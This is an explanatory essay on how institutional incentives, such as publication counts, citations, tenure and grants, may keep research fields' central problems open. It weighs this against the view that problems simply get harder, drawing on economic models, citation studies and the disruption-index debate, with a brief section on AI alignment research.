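# Why research output can grow while a field's central problems stay open: the role of institutional incentives

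## What does it mean for research output to grow while the central problem stays open?

Most research fields have a central question that their members say the field exists to answer. Fields also produce papers, datasets and trained students, and a field can publish more every year for decades while its central question stays open. One common explanation is that universities and funding agencies reward work they can count at the end of the year, so researchers do more of it.

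*Output* here means anything a field produces that can be counted, such as papers, citations, grants, datasets and trained students. The *central problem* is the question the field exists to answer, and a solution counts only if the field's own members accept it as one. *Resolution* means solving that problem or showing that it can't be solved as posed. In research on the origin of life, a new experiment on how RNA might form without living cells adds to output, but resolution would require an account of how life arose from non-living chemistry that the field's own chemists and biologists accept. A negative answer also counts as resolution. In 1882, for example, Ferdinand von Lindemann proved a result about pi that rules out constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only ruler and compass.

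Universities and funders have to decide every year whom to pay, so they can't wait for a field's central problem to be solved. Nobody can predict when the solution will come, if it comes at all, and a year beforehand the field may look much as it did twenty years earlier. Output can be counted every year, so they go by that, or by other researchers' opinions of it. This does no harm if output is a good guide to who is getting closer to an answer, but if it is a poor guide, the yearly decisions might pull people away from the central problem and help keep it open.

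The usual example is the physicist Peter Higgs, who predicted a new particle in 1964. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found it in 2012. According to FirstPrinciples' *Is it time for “publish or perish” to perish?*, Higgs published fewer than ten papers after the 1964 work and said in 2013, "Today I wouldn't get an academic job." In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) call the remark speculative and think a young Higgs might well get a job today, but might not do particularly well in it.

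### How a research career works

A research career starts with a doctorate, which takes several years of supervised work and ends in a thesis. The researcher then takes one or more temporary posts as a postdoc, usually in a senior scientist's group. In the United States, the next step is a tenure-track job, a probationary period of some years after which the university either grants tenure, a permanent post, or the researcher leaves. Other countries arrange this differently, but most have some stage at which only a limited number of researchers can move from temporary to permanent work.

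Duan, Memon and colleagues (2024), in *Where postdoctoral journeys lead*, followed 45,572 people who had held a postdoc and then either took a faculty job or left academia. Of these, 41% left. Those who had published a "hit" during the postdoc, meaning a paper among the most cited 5% in its field, were more likely to stay. Youyou and Feng (2025), in *Rethinking postdoc careers through the science of science*, report that below 60% of those without such a paper stayed, compared with above 65% of those with one. The gap is smaller than the phrase "publish or perish" suggests. It is also a correlation. Some postdocs leave because they prefer other work, and whatever helps a person write a well-cited paper may also help in a job interview.

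Researchers need more publications to get hired than they once did, at least in some places. Smaldino and McElreath cite a count of evolutionary biologists hired by the CNRS, France's national research organisation. New recruits averaged 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. Some of the increase may reflect longer author lists, since a paper with eight authors goes on eight CVs.

Tenure affects how much faculty publish. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tracked 12,611 US faculty members across 15 disciplines for five years before and after the tenure decision. Publication rates rose steeply through the probationary years and typically peaked the year before tenure. The pattern was the same whether people got tenure six or fourteen years after the doctorate, so age or experience alone can't explain it.

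### How a research budget works

In many fields, the head of a laboratory has to find money beyond their own salary to pay for students, postdocs, equipment and materials, and most of it comes from grants. The applicant writes a proposal that sets out a question, a method and a budget. Other researchers in the field judge it, a practice known as peer review, and the funder pays for the proposals it ranks highest until the money runs out.

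NIH's *The Peer Review Process* describes how the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, reviews grant applications in two rounds. A panel rates scientific and technical merit, and then an advisory council considers whether the project fits the mission of the institute that would pay for it. For most project grant applications due since January 2025, according to NIH's *Simplifying Review of Research Project Grant Applications*, the panel concentrates on whether the project should and can be done. Reviewers now assess applicants and their institutions only in relation to the proposed work, because NIH wants reputation to have less influence.

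Competition has become much tighter. NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) gives these figures for research project grants:

| Fiscal year | Applications | New and renewed awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 51,883 | 11,052 | 21.3% |
| 2024 | 55,418 | 10,265 | 18.5% |
| 2025 | 62,592 | 8,161 | 13.0% |

Total spending on these grants rose by 3% in the last year, so a shrinking budget did not cause the drop in awards. NIH attributes the drop partly to paying for more multi-year grants up front, which means some of it may be temporary. Still, an applicant in 2025 had about a one in eight chance of getting a grant.

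A grant often lasts three to five years, a period called the grant cycle, after which the researcher must apply again. In its figures on early-career applicants, NIH (2026) counts researchers as "at-risk" if they have held a substantial NIH award and will have no NIH funding next year unless they win a new award now. These researchers need results to show before their current grant ends.

### What the committees see

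Hiring, promotion and grant committees rarely have time to read everything an applicant has written. They see a list of papers, the journals that published them, citation counts, and past grants. The astrophysicist Paul Sutter, writing in the magazine Undark, recalls that when he asked senior scientists how to get a faculty job, they all told him, "Just keep writing papers." Sutter's explanation is that there are too many applicants, and counting papers is an easy way to filter them.

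Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, collected 532 policies on promotion to full professor from 121 countries and weighted them by each country's number of researchers. Quantitative measures of research output appeared in 92% and qualitative ones in 77%. About 62% mentioned the number of publications and 27% mentioned citations. Success in winning funding appeared in 79%, so a grant can help a researcher get promoted as well as pay for research. Committees may weigh these criteria differently in practice than the written policies suggest. The policies also cover only promotion to full professor, and a postdoc looking for a first permanent job may face quite different standards.

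One number deserves a closer look, because it turns a whole career into a single figure. Hirsch, in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*, proposed the h-index in 2005. A researcher has an index of *h* if *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each. Three invented researchers show how it behaves:

- Ana has five papers with 10, 8, 5, 4 and 1 citations. Four of them have at least 4 citations, so *h* = 4.
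- Ben has thirty papers with 3 citations each, so *h* = 3.
- Cleo has two papers with 5,000 citations each, so *h* = 2.

Hirsch also worked out how the index grows over a career. Suppose someone publishes *p* papers a year and each paper gains *c* new citations every year. After *n* years the oldest papers have plenty of citations and the newest have few. The index sits at the paper whose citations just equal its place in the list. If that paper came out in year *y*, then *py* = *h* and (*n* − *y*)*c* = *h*, which together give

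*h* = *cn* / (1 + *c*/*p*).

If a researcher publishes two papers a year and each paper gains two new citations a year, their *h*-index rises by 1 a year. Doubling either the number of papers or the citations per paper raises that rate to 1.33. But *h* can't exceed the total number of papers, however often they are cited, so someone who spends ten years on a hard problem and publishes once gains at most one point, even if that paper solves the problem.

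Hirsch anticipated this, warning that the index undersells an author with a few seminal papers, that people outside the mainstream will not reach the highest values, and that nobody should decide tenure on one number. Hirsch also suggests, "with large error bars", that an *h* of 10 to 12 might be typical for tenure at a major research university. The index does track something real, since 84% of the recent physics Nobel laureates whose records Hirsch could identify had an *h* of at least 30.

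### Incentive effects, selection effects and Goodhart's law

A reward can change a field in two ways. People may change what they do to earn it, which is an *incentive effect*. There can also be a *selection effect*, in which people work as before, but those whose work fits the reward stay and the others leave. Both effects occurred at Safelite, a US car-glass company, when it moved its windscreen installers from hourly wages to pay per piece in 1994 and 1995. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) found that average output rose by about 36%. More than half of the gain came from the average worker installing more glass. Some of the rest came from the most productive workers staying longer and from the firm hiring more workers like them.

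Smaldino and McElreath argue that selection alone could reshape a science. Laboratories differ in their habits. Habits that produce publications help researchers get jobs, and those researchers pass the habits on to their students. The habits can spread without anyone cheating or planning it. Smaldino and McElreath compare this to giraffes, whose necks grew longer over generations because long-necked animals left more offspring, not because any one animal stretched.

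Job security should free researchers to work on a hard problem if incentives are holding them back, but it may do very little if selection has already removed the people who would have tried.

The effects of incentives and selection are hard to separate in practice. Tripodi and colleagues found that output fell after tenure in mathematics, economics and sociology, as we would expect if the prospect of tenure had been motivating researchers. In laboratory sciences, output stayed near its peak. Selection could explain that, but so could the need for grants, which laboratory heads still have to win after tenure.

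*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people are told to hit a target based on it. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) gives an example from English health care. The government set a target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. In many places, patients then could not book an appointment more than 48 hours ahead. The figures looked fine, but anyone who wanted to see a doctor the following week was worse off.

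The research equivalent is to split one finding across several papers, which raises the publication count without adding knowledge. Bevan and Hood also point out that when the reported numbers hit the target, the people in charge can't tell from those numbers whether all is well or whether unmeasured work has suffered. Research funders face this difficulty because progress towards resolving a central problem is mostly unmeasured.

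### What an incentive explanation has to show

It is easy to go from "universities count papers" to "that is why the problem is still open". Getting there properly takes three steps:

1. A reward exists: jobs, promotion, money or standing depend on some feature of a researcher's work.
2. The reward changes which problems people work on, through incentives, selection or both.
3. That change slows resolution of the central problem.

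The promotion policies that Lim and colleagues collected are decent evidence of a reward. Evidence about which problems researchers choose is harder to find, because much of the literature concerns how many papers they publish or how carefully they work. Smaldino and McElreath's argument, for instance, is about poor methods, which a field could use while working directly on its central problem.

Some evidence bears on how researchers choose topics. In *When university metrics backfire* (2026), published by the British higher education think tank HEPI, a researcher lists fitting topics to what journals seem to want among the ways academics may respond to performance pressure. This supports the idea that it happens but doesn't show how often. Tripodi and colleagues provide more evidence by comparing the same people before and after tenure. About two-thirds took up at least one new topic in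 the five years after tenure, and their work became more novel, meaning that it departed further from earlier research. Nearly all of them also kept at least one old topic, so few had been waiting for tenure to abandon their old topics entirely.

None of this evidence establishes the third step, that a reward delays the resolution of a central problem. A novel paper may not advance a central problem, and in this case the post-tenure work also produced fewer highly cited papers. Ideally, a study would compare researchers working on the same problem under different rewards and see who gets further. Such comparisons are rare because central problems are few and take decades.

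A central problem may also stay open for reasons other than poor incentives, and these need to be ruled out. Researchers may avoid the problem because nobody has a promising approach, in which case it is sensible to work on something else. Cautious work sometimes produces the tool that is later used to solve the problem. Or the problem may be so hard that it would have stayed open under any system of rewards.

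### AI alignment

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Its core problems are the ones that researchers expect to determine whether very capable AI is safe, such as how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do, and how to make good behaviour learned in training carry over to situations that training did not cover. The field's literature is growing quickly, but researchers don't fully agree on what a solution would look like, so one is harder to recognise than in mathematics. Alignment researchers work for three kinds of employer, and an incentive that is strong at one may be weak or missing at another. Universities hire and promote them through much the same system as other academics. Nonprofits depend largely on grants and donations. AI companies pay them out of investment and revenue, and also build and sell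 the systems whose safety is in question.

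## Could hard problems, rather than bad incentives, explain slow progress?

A central problem may stay open because it is hard. Researchers tend to solve the easier problems first, so the ones that remain get harder, and a field may need more and more people to make the same amount of progress. An incentive explanation attributes the same slowdown to rewards that draw people towards other work. In the United States, this disagreement is also political. Ritter (2026) writes in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* that the White House science office appears to blame failings at universities and federal funding agencies, while many economists think that discoveries have become harder to make.

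### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence for difficulty comes from the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They treat economic growth as the product of two things:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If the number of researchers doubles and growth stays the same, research productivity has halved. For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues measured growth in total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers. Since the 1930s, that number has risen by a factor of 23 while growth has fallen by a little under half, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year.

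"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also examines single technologies, because the national figure could be misleading. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease.

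These numbers depend on Bloom and colleagues' definition of ideas as proportional improvements. Suppose a field yields 2 tonnes of wheat and researchers add 0.1 tonnes every year, which is a 5% improvement at first. Once the yield reaches 4 tonnes, the same 0.1 tonnes is only a 2.5% improvement, so measured research productivity has halved. Bloom and colleagues say that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

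Ritter points out that, despite its title, the paper mostly shows that research has slowed down, not why. The 41-fold fall could mean that the problems got harder, or that researchers increasingly worked on the wrong ones. Economic growth is also a poor measure of progress on most central problems. For example, a complete account of how life began might not raise productivity at all.

Still, academic rewards don't easily explain the chip example. Chip makers profit from better chips and have little reason to care about their engineers' citation counts. Companies can also have bad incentives, but these differ from the academic ones.

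In 2009, the economist Benjamin Jones suggested that discovery might get harder because, as knowledge accumulates, newcomers have to learn more before they can add to it. This idea is known as the *burden of knowledge*. Sobkowicz (2026) writes in *Below the Surface* that people therefore specialise, start their innovative work later and gather into teams. Consistent with this, Jones found that inventors were getting older when they first patented something and that research teams were growing. But a longer wait for a permanent job could also delay a first invention, and expensive equipment could also make teams larger. Nor can longer training fully explain slow progress, since Ritter notes that the research workforce has grown a lot even after a discount for the extra years of study.

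The claim that little remains to be discovered, a stronger version of the difficulty argument, has a poor record. Sobkowicz recalls that Albert Michelson and Lord Kelvin predicted the end of physics just before its most revolutionary period, in the early twentieth century. Researchers who lack good approaches can easily conclude that there is little left to find.

### How could citations discourage exploration?

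Bhattacharya and Packalen (2020), in *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives*, think the main trouble is that scientists have too little reason to develop new ideas. Their model follows an idea through its life:

1. **Exploration.** Somebody has a new idea. This costs little, but nobody knows yet whether the idea is useful. ACSH's *Where Have All the Good Ideas Gone?*, an article about the model from the American Council on Science and Health, explains that a whole community has to work on an idea before it can become a breakthrough. Most of this early work comes to nothing.
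2. **Breakthrough.** Researchers discover what the idea is good for. Many others now want to use it, so papers about it attract a lot of citations.
3. **Incremental advance.** The idea is mature and researchers refine it. Each paper adds less, but projects seldom fail and there are plenty of people to cite them.

A researcher who wants citations would rather work on ideas that others have already explored. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paper on an untested idea has a 1 in 20 chance of getting 100 citations and otherwise gets 2, for an average of about 7, while a paper on an idea known to work reliably gets 15. Somebody who enjoys exploring might accept the lower average if citations hardly affected their career. If jobs and grants depend on citations, exploring makes both harder to get. When fewer people explore, fewer ideas reach the breakthrough stage, so eventually there is less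 good work for everyone else to join.

Bhattacharya and Packalen argue that something like this happened over the last five decades, as citations became the dominant way to judge scientists. They also find that novelty measures correlate with citation measures but are distinct from them. Universities and funders could therefore reward novelty separately, and Bhattacharya and Packalen think they should.

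The mechanism is plausible, but a model can only show that citations *could* cause stagnation. The timing doesn't fit well with citations explaining most of the slowdown. According to Bloom and colleagues, US research productivity fell 41-fold in total. It fell by a factor of 8 between the 1960s and the 2000s, and by a factor of about 5 earlier, before citations dominated evaluation. The rate of decline was roughly 5% a year in both periods. If citation counts had caused most of the decline, we would expect it to speed up as they spread. They may still have harmed academic science in ways that would barely affect national growth figures.

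### Can a field become too big?

A field might also slow down because too many people publish in it, even if the problems are no harder and everyone has good intentions. Chu and Evans (2021) tested this in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. The papers date from 1960 to 2014, according to Axios' *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science*.

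Chu and Evans suggest that a field's size might matter partly because readers and reviewers are overloaded. They can't consider every new paper on its merits, so they judge each one by how it relates to papers they already know. Authors respond by tying their work to those same papers, and ideas that fit none of them are less likely to be published or read.

New ideas also compete with each other for attention. Chu and Evans compare a field to a pile of sand. If grains fall slowly, one may eventually set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall quickly, many small slides interfere with each other and none spreads far. Similarly, a good paper published among thousands of others may never get enough attention to change the field.

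As electrical and electronic engineering grew, its citations became more concentrated:

| Papers published per year | Share of citations to the top 1% of papers | Share to the least-cited half |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 11.9% | slightly above 20% |
| 100,000 | 16.7% | slightly above 20% |

The list of leading papers also changes less in large fields. Chu and Evans compared each field's 50 most-cited papers with the same list a year later, using a correlation that equals 1 if the order stays the same. They estimate that the correlation rises from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in one with 100,000. Papers that reached the top 0.1% typically took nine years to do so in small fields but less than a year in the largest, where most papers never reached it. That suggests people no longer find important work gradually, by following up references.

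I'd expect some of this from arithmetic alone.

In a small field, a handful of citations can move a paper several places up the list, so the order changes more by chance. A list can also be stable without the field being stuck, because researchers go on citing a standard method for as long as they use it. Chu and Evans acknowledge that they can't rule out other causes. The most obvious is age, since a young field may try many directions, settle on one that works, and then grow because it works. But they find that size has an effect beyond that of time, and that veteran researchers cite the leading papers more as their field grows. Because these are the same people behaving differently, changes in who works in the field can't be the whole explanation.

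Incentives contribute to this indirectly. Pressure to publish makes fields bigger, but so does hiring more scientists, and a field could still be overcrowded if each member wrote one careful paper a year.

### Have papers become less disruptive?

The most disputed evidence of a slowdown concerns "disruptive" papers, which lead later researchers to stop relying on earlier work. Park, Leahey and Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023 that the average disruptiveness of papers had fallen by around 90% between 1945 and 2010 (recounted in Curry and Waltman, 2026, *Disruption eruption*).

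Their measure, the consolidation-disruption or CD index, sorts later papers into three groups:

- *F* is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- *B* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- *R* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The index is then

CD = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*).

The index runs from −1, when everyone who cites the paper also cites its predecessors, to 1, when nobody does. *How Hard Is It to Impact the Impact of Your Paper?* (2026) gives an example with *F* = 3, *B* = 2 and *R* = 1, which makes the index 1/6, or about 0.17.

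Suppose that a database has lost this paper's reference list. All five papers that cite it then count towards *F*, while *B* and *R* are zero. This error raises the index to 5/5 = 1, the highest possible score.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argue that data errors produced the apparent decline in disruption. A bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with a disruption score of 1 from the original charts, although they remained in the analysis. When such records are excluded, the decline almost disappears for papers and shrinks substantially for patents. They also inspected 100 papers with a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 93 did have references. Older records are more likely to be incomplete, according to Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where most of these critics work,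 so better record-keeping could look like a fall in disruption.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that the critics used a worse database. The original study relied mainly on Web of Science, which is closed, so the critics turned to an open alternative, SciSciNet. Park and colleagues found that about a fifth of the critics' sample wasn't research. It included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which cite nothing. Of the 100 papers the critics inspected, 48 were also in Web of Science, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. Some important research, such as Dennis Gabor's invention of holography, has no references, so removing every paper without them would discard real evidence.

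Park and colleagues also ran the critics' own statistical model, which treats papers without references separately, on the original data. Disruptiveness still fell, by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They point out that a change of this size would move a median paper to the 93rd percentile. But the original averages had fallen much further, for example from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences, though the comparison is rough because the model also adjusts for changes in citation habits. Most papers score close to zero, so a small change in the index can move a paper past a large share of the others. This helps explain why one side says most of the decline has gone while the other says a large decline remains.

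Even the remaining decline may partly reflect how the index works. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) finds that the index falls steeply as reference lists grow to about 30 items. A longer list gives later papers more chances to cite something on it, which increases *R*. If *R* in the example rose from 1 to 21, the index would drop from 0.17 to 0.04, even if the paper itself were cited exactly as before. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) make a related objection in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. As The Economist summarises it, more papers mean more work to cite, so average scores should fall anyway. Their reanalysis suggests that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

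*Nature* published the critique and the reply together in August 2026, and Curry and Waltman consider the dispute unsettled. The fall of around 90% seems to be an unreliable estimate of how much science has changed, but a smaller decline remains possible.

### Why can't trends settle the question?

Evidence for some decline extends beyond the 2023 study. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, collected 105 studies, most of which report a decline. The team includes Park, Leahey and Funk, so it isn't neutral, and many of the studies use versions of the same index. But some use no citations, and these report declines in cars, mobile phones, Brazilian Forró music and Japanese woodblock prints. Woodblock artists weren't subject to academic incentives, so if these declines are real, at least some of the pattern must come from something more general, such as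 the way any field or style matures.

The exceptions suggest the same explanation. Disruptiveness rose in fetal surgery while it fell in several other kinds of surgery, and it rose in AI research after 2014. Researchers in these areas also needed publications and grants. New techniques or unexplored territory may have mattered more than these incentives, although promising areas also attract money and hiring.

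Averages can also fall without any loss of important work. If a field publishes 10 disruptive papers among 100 one year and 10 among 1,000 decades later, their share falls from 10% to 1%. One study in the inventory found roughly this pattern between 1965 and 2020. The share of disruptive papers fell from nearly 50% to under 20%, but the number of highly disruptive ones stayed stable. For a central problem, a few papers may matter far more than the average. The paper that solves it may not score as disruptive, since a proof that combines known methods will often be cited alongside the papers that introduced them.

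Difficulty and incentives can also make each other worse. As a problem gets harder, attempts take longer and fail more often, so a university that asks for papers every year will push more people away from the problem, even if its rules stay the same. It makes little sense to divide such a slowdown into a share from difficulty and a share from incentives, because the effect of each depends on the other.

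Researchers can hold difficulty fixed and vary the rewards. In an experiment, a funder might randomly assign similar biologists to different kinds of grant. In a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control, such as a rule change at some universities but not others, divides biologists in much the same way. The biology is equally hard for both groups, so a difference in what they work on is evidence that the rewards matter. Central problems take decades to solve, so most such studies will have to settle for outcomes such as choice of topic or later citations.

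## Why would capable researchers choose safe problems?

A researcher can care about a field's central problem and still have good reasons to work on something else. Suppose a laboratory head, two doctoral students and a postdoc spend four years on a hard problem without success. The head may keep their job, but the younger members will be applying for posts with no results from those years. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, cites an argument that laboratory heads may avoid risk partly to protect the people they supervise. Risky experiments also create a free-rider problem, since everyone benefits if somebody tries them, but each scientist would rather somebody else did.

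A "safe" problem here is one that will probably yield a publishable result. It may still be important, and a risky problem may be pointless.

### What if an employer can measure only part of the job?

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom, discusses a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, while critics thought teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach what the tests covered. The paper shows that the critics could be right, and that a fixed salary can be better than paying for scores even if the tests are accurate.

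The same reasoning applies to a researcher who divides the week between routine papers and the central problem. Let *p* be the hours spent on papers and *q* the hours spent on the central problem. The university can count papers but can't measure progress on the central problem, so it offers a salary *s* plus a reward *a* for each hour's worth of papers. The reward could be money or a better chance of promotion. On average, the researcher gets

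*s* + *ap* − *C*(*p* + *q*),

where *C* is the personal cost of working, such as tiredness and lost evenings. This cost depends only on the total number of hours, so an hour on papers is exactly as tiring as an hour on the central problem. But only the hour on papers earns *a*. If *a* is above zero, the researcher always gains by moving another hour to papers, and ends up with *q* = 0.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, people enjoy work up to a point and need a reward only to go further. Suppose a researcher on a fixed salary is happy to work 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how they are divided. The university can then ask for 20 hours on papers and 20 on the central problem. With a reward for papers, the researcher might work 50 hours, all on papers. The reward looks like a success because output is two and a half times as high, but the researcher has stopped working on the central problem.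 Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, the best reward for the measured one is zero.

This result assumes that the tasks compete for the same hours. If writing routine papers teaches the researcher techniques that make the central problem easier, rewarding papers could help with both. The fixed salary works in the model because a researcher with no preference does what the university asks, but real researchers have preferences, and universities often let them choose.

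Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong rewards only in the first. A university might judge some researchers by their output and pay others a fixed salary to make long attempts at hard problems.

### Why not reward people for taking risks?

A fixed salary gives people no reason to neglect the central problem, but it gives them little reason to work hard. Ideally, a university would reward both effort and risk-taking. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, argue that this is difficult because the people who judge a scientist's career mostly see results. A CV doesn't show how many hours somebody worked or which risky projects failed.

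A project may fail because it was difficult or because the researcher hardly tried. Generous rewards for failure would let people earn a living without working. Rewards for published results keep people working, but they penalise anyone whose risky project fails through bad luck.

Gross and Bergstrom give a numerical example in which a researcher chooses an effort *e* and a risk *r*, both between 0 and 1:

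- The chance of a publishable result is *e*(1 − *r*), so it falls as the risk rises.
- A publishable result has an average scientific value of *r*, so risky projects are worth more when they succeed.
- Multiplying these gives the average value of a project, *er*(1 − *r*).

At full effort, a cautious project with *r* = 0.1 is worth 0.09 on average. The best choice is *r* = 0.5, which is worth 0.25, even though half of these projects produce nothing publishable.

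Very large rewards for the best discoveries, and small ones for everything else, could persuade researchers to take that much risk. But scientists largely set their own rewards, for example through hiring and tenure standards, and they don't want to gamble with their livelihoods. In the example, they prefer to share the rewards more evenly. They then take less risk and make less effort. The average value falls to about 0.203, 19% below the best possible, but the scientists are better off than they would be under more unequal rewards.

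If the people judging careers could see effort, they could reward everyone who worked hard, whatever the result. Researchers would then have no reason to avoid risk, even if nobody else could see how risky their projects were. Gross and Bergstrom therefore exclude very large collaborations, such as those in particle physics, where effort is plainly visible.

The 19% comes from illustrative numbers and isn't an estimate for any real field. Gross and Bergstrom have a proof that researchers take too little risk, but it covers only cases like this one, where effort affects the chance of publication but not the value of what gets published. They expect the result to hold more widely and have found no counterexample. Their model also gives each researcher a single project. A real laboratory can run a risky project alongside several safe ones, or get something useful out of a failed one, and either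 should reduce the penalty.

The model helps explain why funders set up schemes for risky research but still ask applicants what they published with their last grant. Past output may be the only evidence of effort that funders have.

### How often do scientists take risks?

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, looked for risk-taking in biomedical chemistry. They took about 6.5 million abstracts and linked any two chemicals that appeared in the same article. They then checked whether each link published between 1983 and 2008 was new. They also grouped whole articles by the newest thing in each and compared their citations.

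| Strategy | Share of links | Average citations per article | Success rate needed to match a repeat project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a known link | 85.8% | 8.38 | – |
| Link two known chemicals for the first time | 12.4% | 11.00 | 76% of the repeat rate |
| Introduce a new chemical | 1.8% | 12.90 | 65% of the repeat rate |

The last column gives the break-even success rate for a researcher who wants as many citations as possible. For example, if repeat projects succeed 80% of the time, a project that introduces a new chemical must succeed at least 52% of the time to be as attractive. Foster and colleagues think real success rates for new work are probably lower than this, so a researcher who wants citations should usually choose a repeat project. But they had no data on failed projects, so this is a judgement about what is plausible, not a measurement.

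The 85.8% is a share of links, not papers. An article that mentions four chemicals contains six links, so even if one is an important discovery, the other five may count as repeats. Some chemicals appear together only incidentally. If risky projects fail more often, fewer of them are published, so scientists attempt more of them than the published record shows.

There were 22 times as many untried links as known ones in 1983 and 188 times as many by 2008, yet researchers' mix of strategies hardly changed. Foster and colleagues conclude that researchers were leaving more and more opportunities unexplored, though many of the untried links were surely worthless.

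### How can a field become cautious if nobody changes their mind?

The researchers in these models choose projects with rewards in mind. But as Smaldino and McElreath argue, selection can change a field even if nobody chooses projects this way.

Smaldino and McElreath tested their argument by simulating a population of laboratories. As O'Connor describes the model, laboratories do research in each round and receive credit for what they publish. An old laboratory then closes, and a student from a successful one opens a new laboratory with similar methods. Careless methods spread because they produce publishable results faster, and false findings become more common. Repeating earlier experiments slows this down but doesn't stop it.

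Their model concerns methods, but the logic carries over to the choice of problem. Imagine a field with 100 laboratories, half on safe problems and half on hard ones. A safe laboratory publishes 2 papers a year and a hard one publishes 0.5. Together, the safe laboratories publish 100 papers and the hard ones 25. If new posts go to students in proportion to papers, and students keep to their supervisor's kind of problem, 25 out of every 125 posts go to people working on hard problems. That is 20%. The same calculation gives the later rounds:

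| Round | Hard laboratories for each safe one | Share working on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1/4 | 20% |
| 2 | 1/16 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 1/64 | 1.5% |

The hard problems in this field have lost nearly all their researchers, even though no one in it has ever chosen a problem to please a hiring committee.

The example assumes that committees consider only the number of papers. If they gave one paper on a hard problem as much weight as four on safe ones, the split would stay at 50%. How closely real hiring follows publication counts is an empirical question.

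O'Connor adapted the selection model to safe and risky science and found that selection can favour risk. In this version, safe laboratories succeed 80% of the time and earn 1 unit of credit for each success. Risky laboratories succeed less often, and many never do, but each success earns them far more credit, 10 units in one set of simulations. In those simulations, risky laboratories averaged only about 0.5 units a round, compared with 0.8 for safe ones, yet each kind took over the field equally often. This happened because students from the most successful laboratories get the new posts, and a lucky risky laboratory collects more credit than any safe one. Fiercer competition for posts helped risky laboratories even more.

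In O'Connor's model, risky laboratories did worse when students couldn't repeat their supervisor's success. A student of an expert on salamanders can go on to study salamanders, but a student of Einstein can't count on having ideas as good as Einstein's. O'Connor also warns that the model leaves out the short time young researchers have to publish before they need a job, which probably favours dependable projects. A breakthrough after ten years may bring enormous credit, but the students who worked on it will have needed jobs several years earlier.

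### What if a problem is both important and solvable?

Researchers don't avoid every important problem. If everyone can see that a problem matters and roughly how to solve it, several teams may race to be first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied such races in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Most journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that also holds standard measures of how well they did the work.

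Hill and Stein measured three things for 20,434 newly solved structures:

- *Potential* is the number of citations they would predict from facts known beforehand, such as the species the protein comes from and how many papers had already discussed it. They express it as a percentile.
- *Competition* means that a second team had already deposited a nearly identical protein when the first team's structure came out.
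- *Quality* combines the sharpness of the X-ray data, how well the proposed structure fits data that the researchers set aside for checking, and how many implausible angles it contains.

Hill and Stein then compared proteins at the 90th percentile for potential with those at the 10th. In ordinary university and company laboratories, high-potential proteins were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The pattern was similar among projects by the same laboratory head, so careless researchers choosing high-potential proteins can't explain it.

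Important proteins might have lower-quality structures because they are harder to solve. Hill and Stein checked this with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to solve a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they have less reason to race. The quality of their structures also fell as potential rose, but less steeply. From the difference, Hill and Stein estimate that competition lowers the quality of high-potential structures by 0.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this would move an average structure down to about the 34th percentile. The estimate assumes that the added difficulty of important proteins is the same for both kinds of team.

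A survey experiment supports the idea that researchers rush when they have rivals. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. They randomly told some that a rival team was very probably doing the same work, and others that very probably no rival was. Biologists told of a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. Those who expected a rival scored only 3.4% lower on planned quality checks, although people may not like to admit that they would skip checks.

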